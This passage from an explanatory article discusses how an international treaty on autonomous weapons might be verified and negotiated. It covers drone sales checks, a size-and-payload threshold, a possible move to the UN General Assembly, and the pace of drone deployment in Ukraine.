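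The objection about enforcement is harder to answer. Choussat notes that drones are difficult to restrict because they have many civilian and ordinary military uses, and an inspector cannot tell from the outside whether a drone will wait for a person's decision. Russell replies that chemical weapons are easy to make, yet the treaty against them has prevented mass production, partly because chemical companies must check who is buying large quantities. Drone makers could do the same. These checks would suit the danger he describes, since a drone treaty doesn't have to stop every homemade drone if it keeps millions of drones off the market. It would be much less effective while countries at war are buying millions for legitimate defence.

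A narrower treaty might be easier to verify. In 2019 a small group of supporters and opponents of a ban met at Tegmark's house and considered a minimum size and explosive payload for autonomous weapons. The precedent is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams. Such a rule would outlaw swarms of tiny drones but allow autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. Inspectors could check compliance more easily because weighing a drone is simpler than examining its software. Russell considers the rule better than nothing, but fears that it would make machines that choose whom to kill generally acceptable, and that manufacturers would keep pressing for a lower limit. The war in Ukraine has added another difficulty, because a threshold high enough to cover the small attack drones used there would forbid both armies to automate the weapon they rely on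 most.

Supporters could also leave the Convention and negotiate elsewhere, as Løvold recommends. Russell expected the matter to move to the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. He cited the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the Assembly adopted in 1996 after a body that worked by consensus had failed to agree. But that treaty has still not come into force, because several countries with nuclear weapons have not ratified it. A drone treaty without Russia and the United States could set a standard and restrain manufacturers in the countries that joined, but it would not bind two of the armies most likely to build large autonomous forces.

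Either route risks being too slow to keep up with deployment. Ukraine's ground-robot missions doubled about every four and a half months in 2026, while the experts in Geneva have two years just to draft a text and recommend whether it should be binding.
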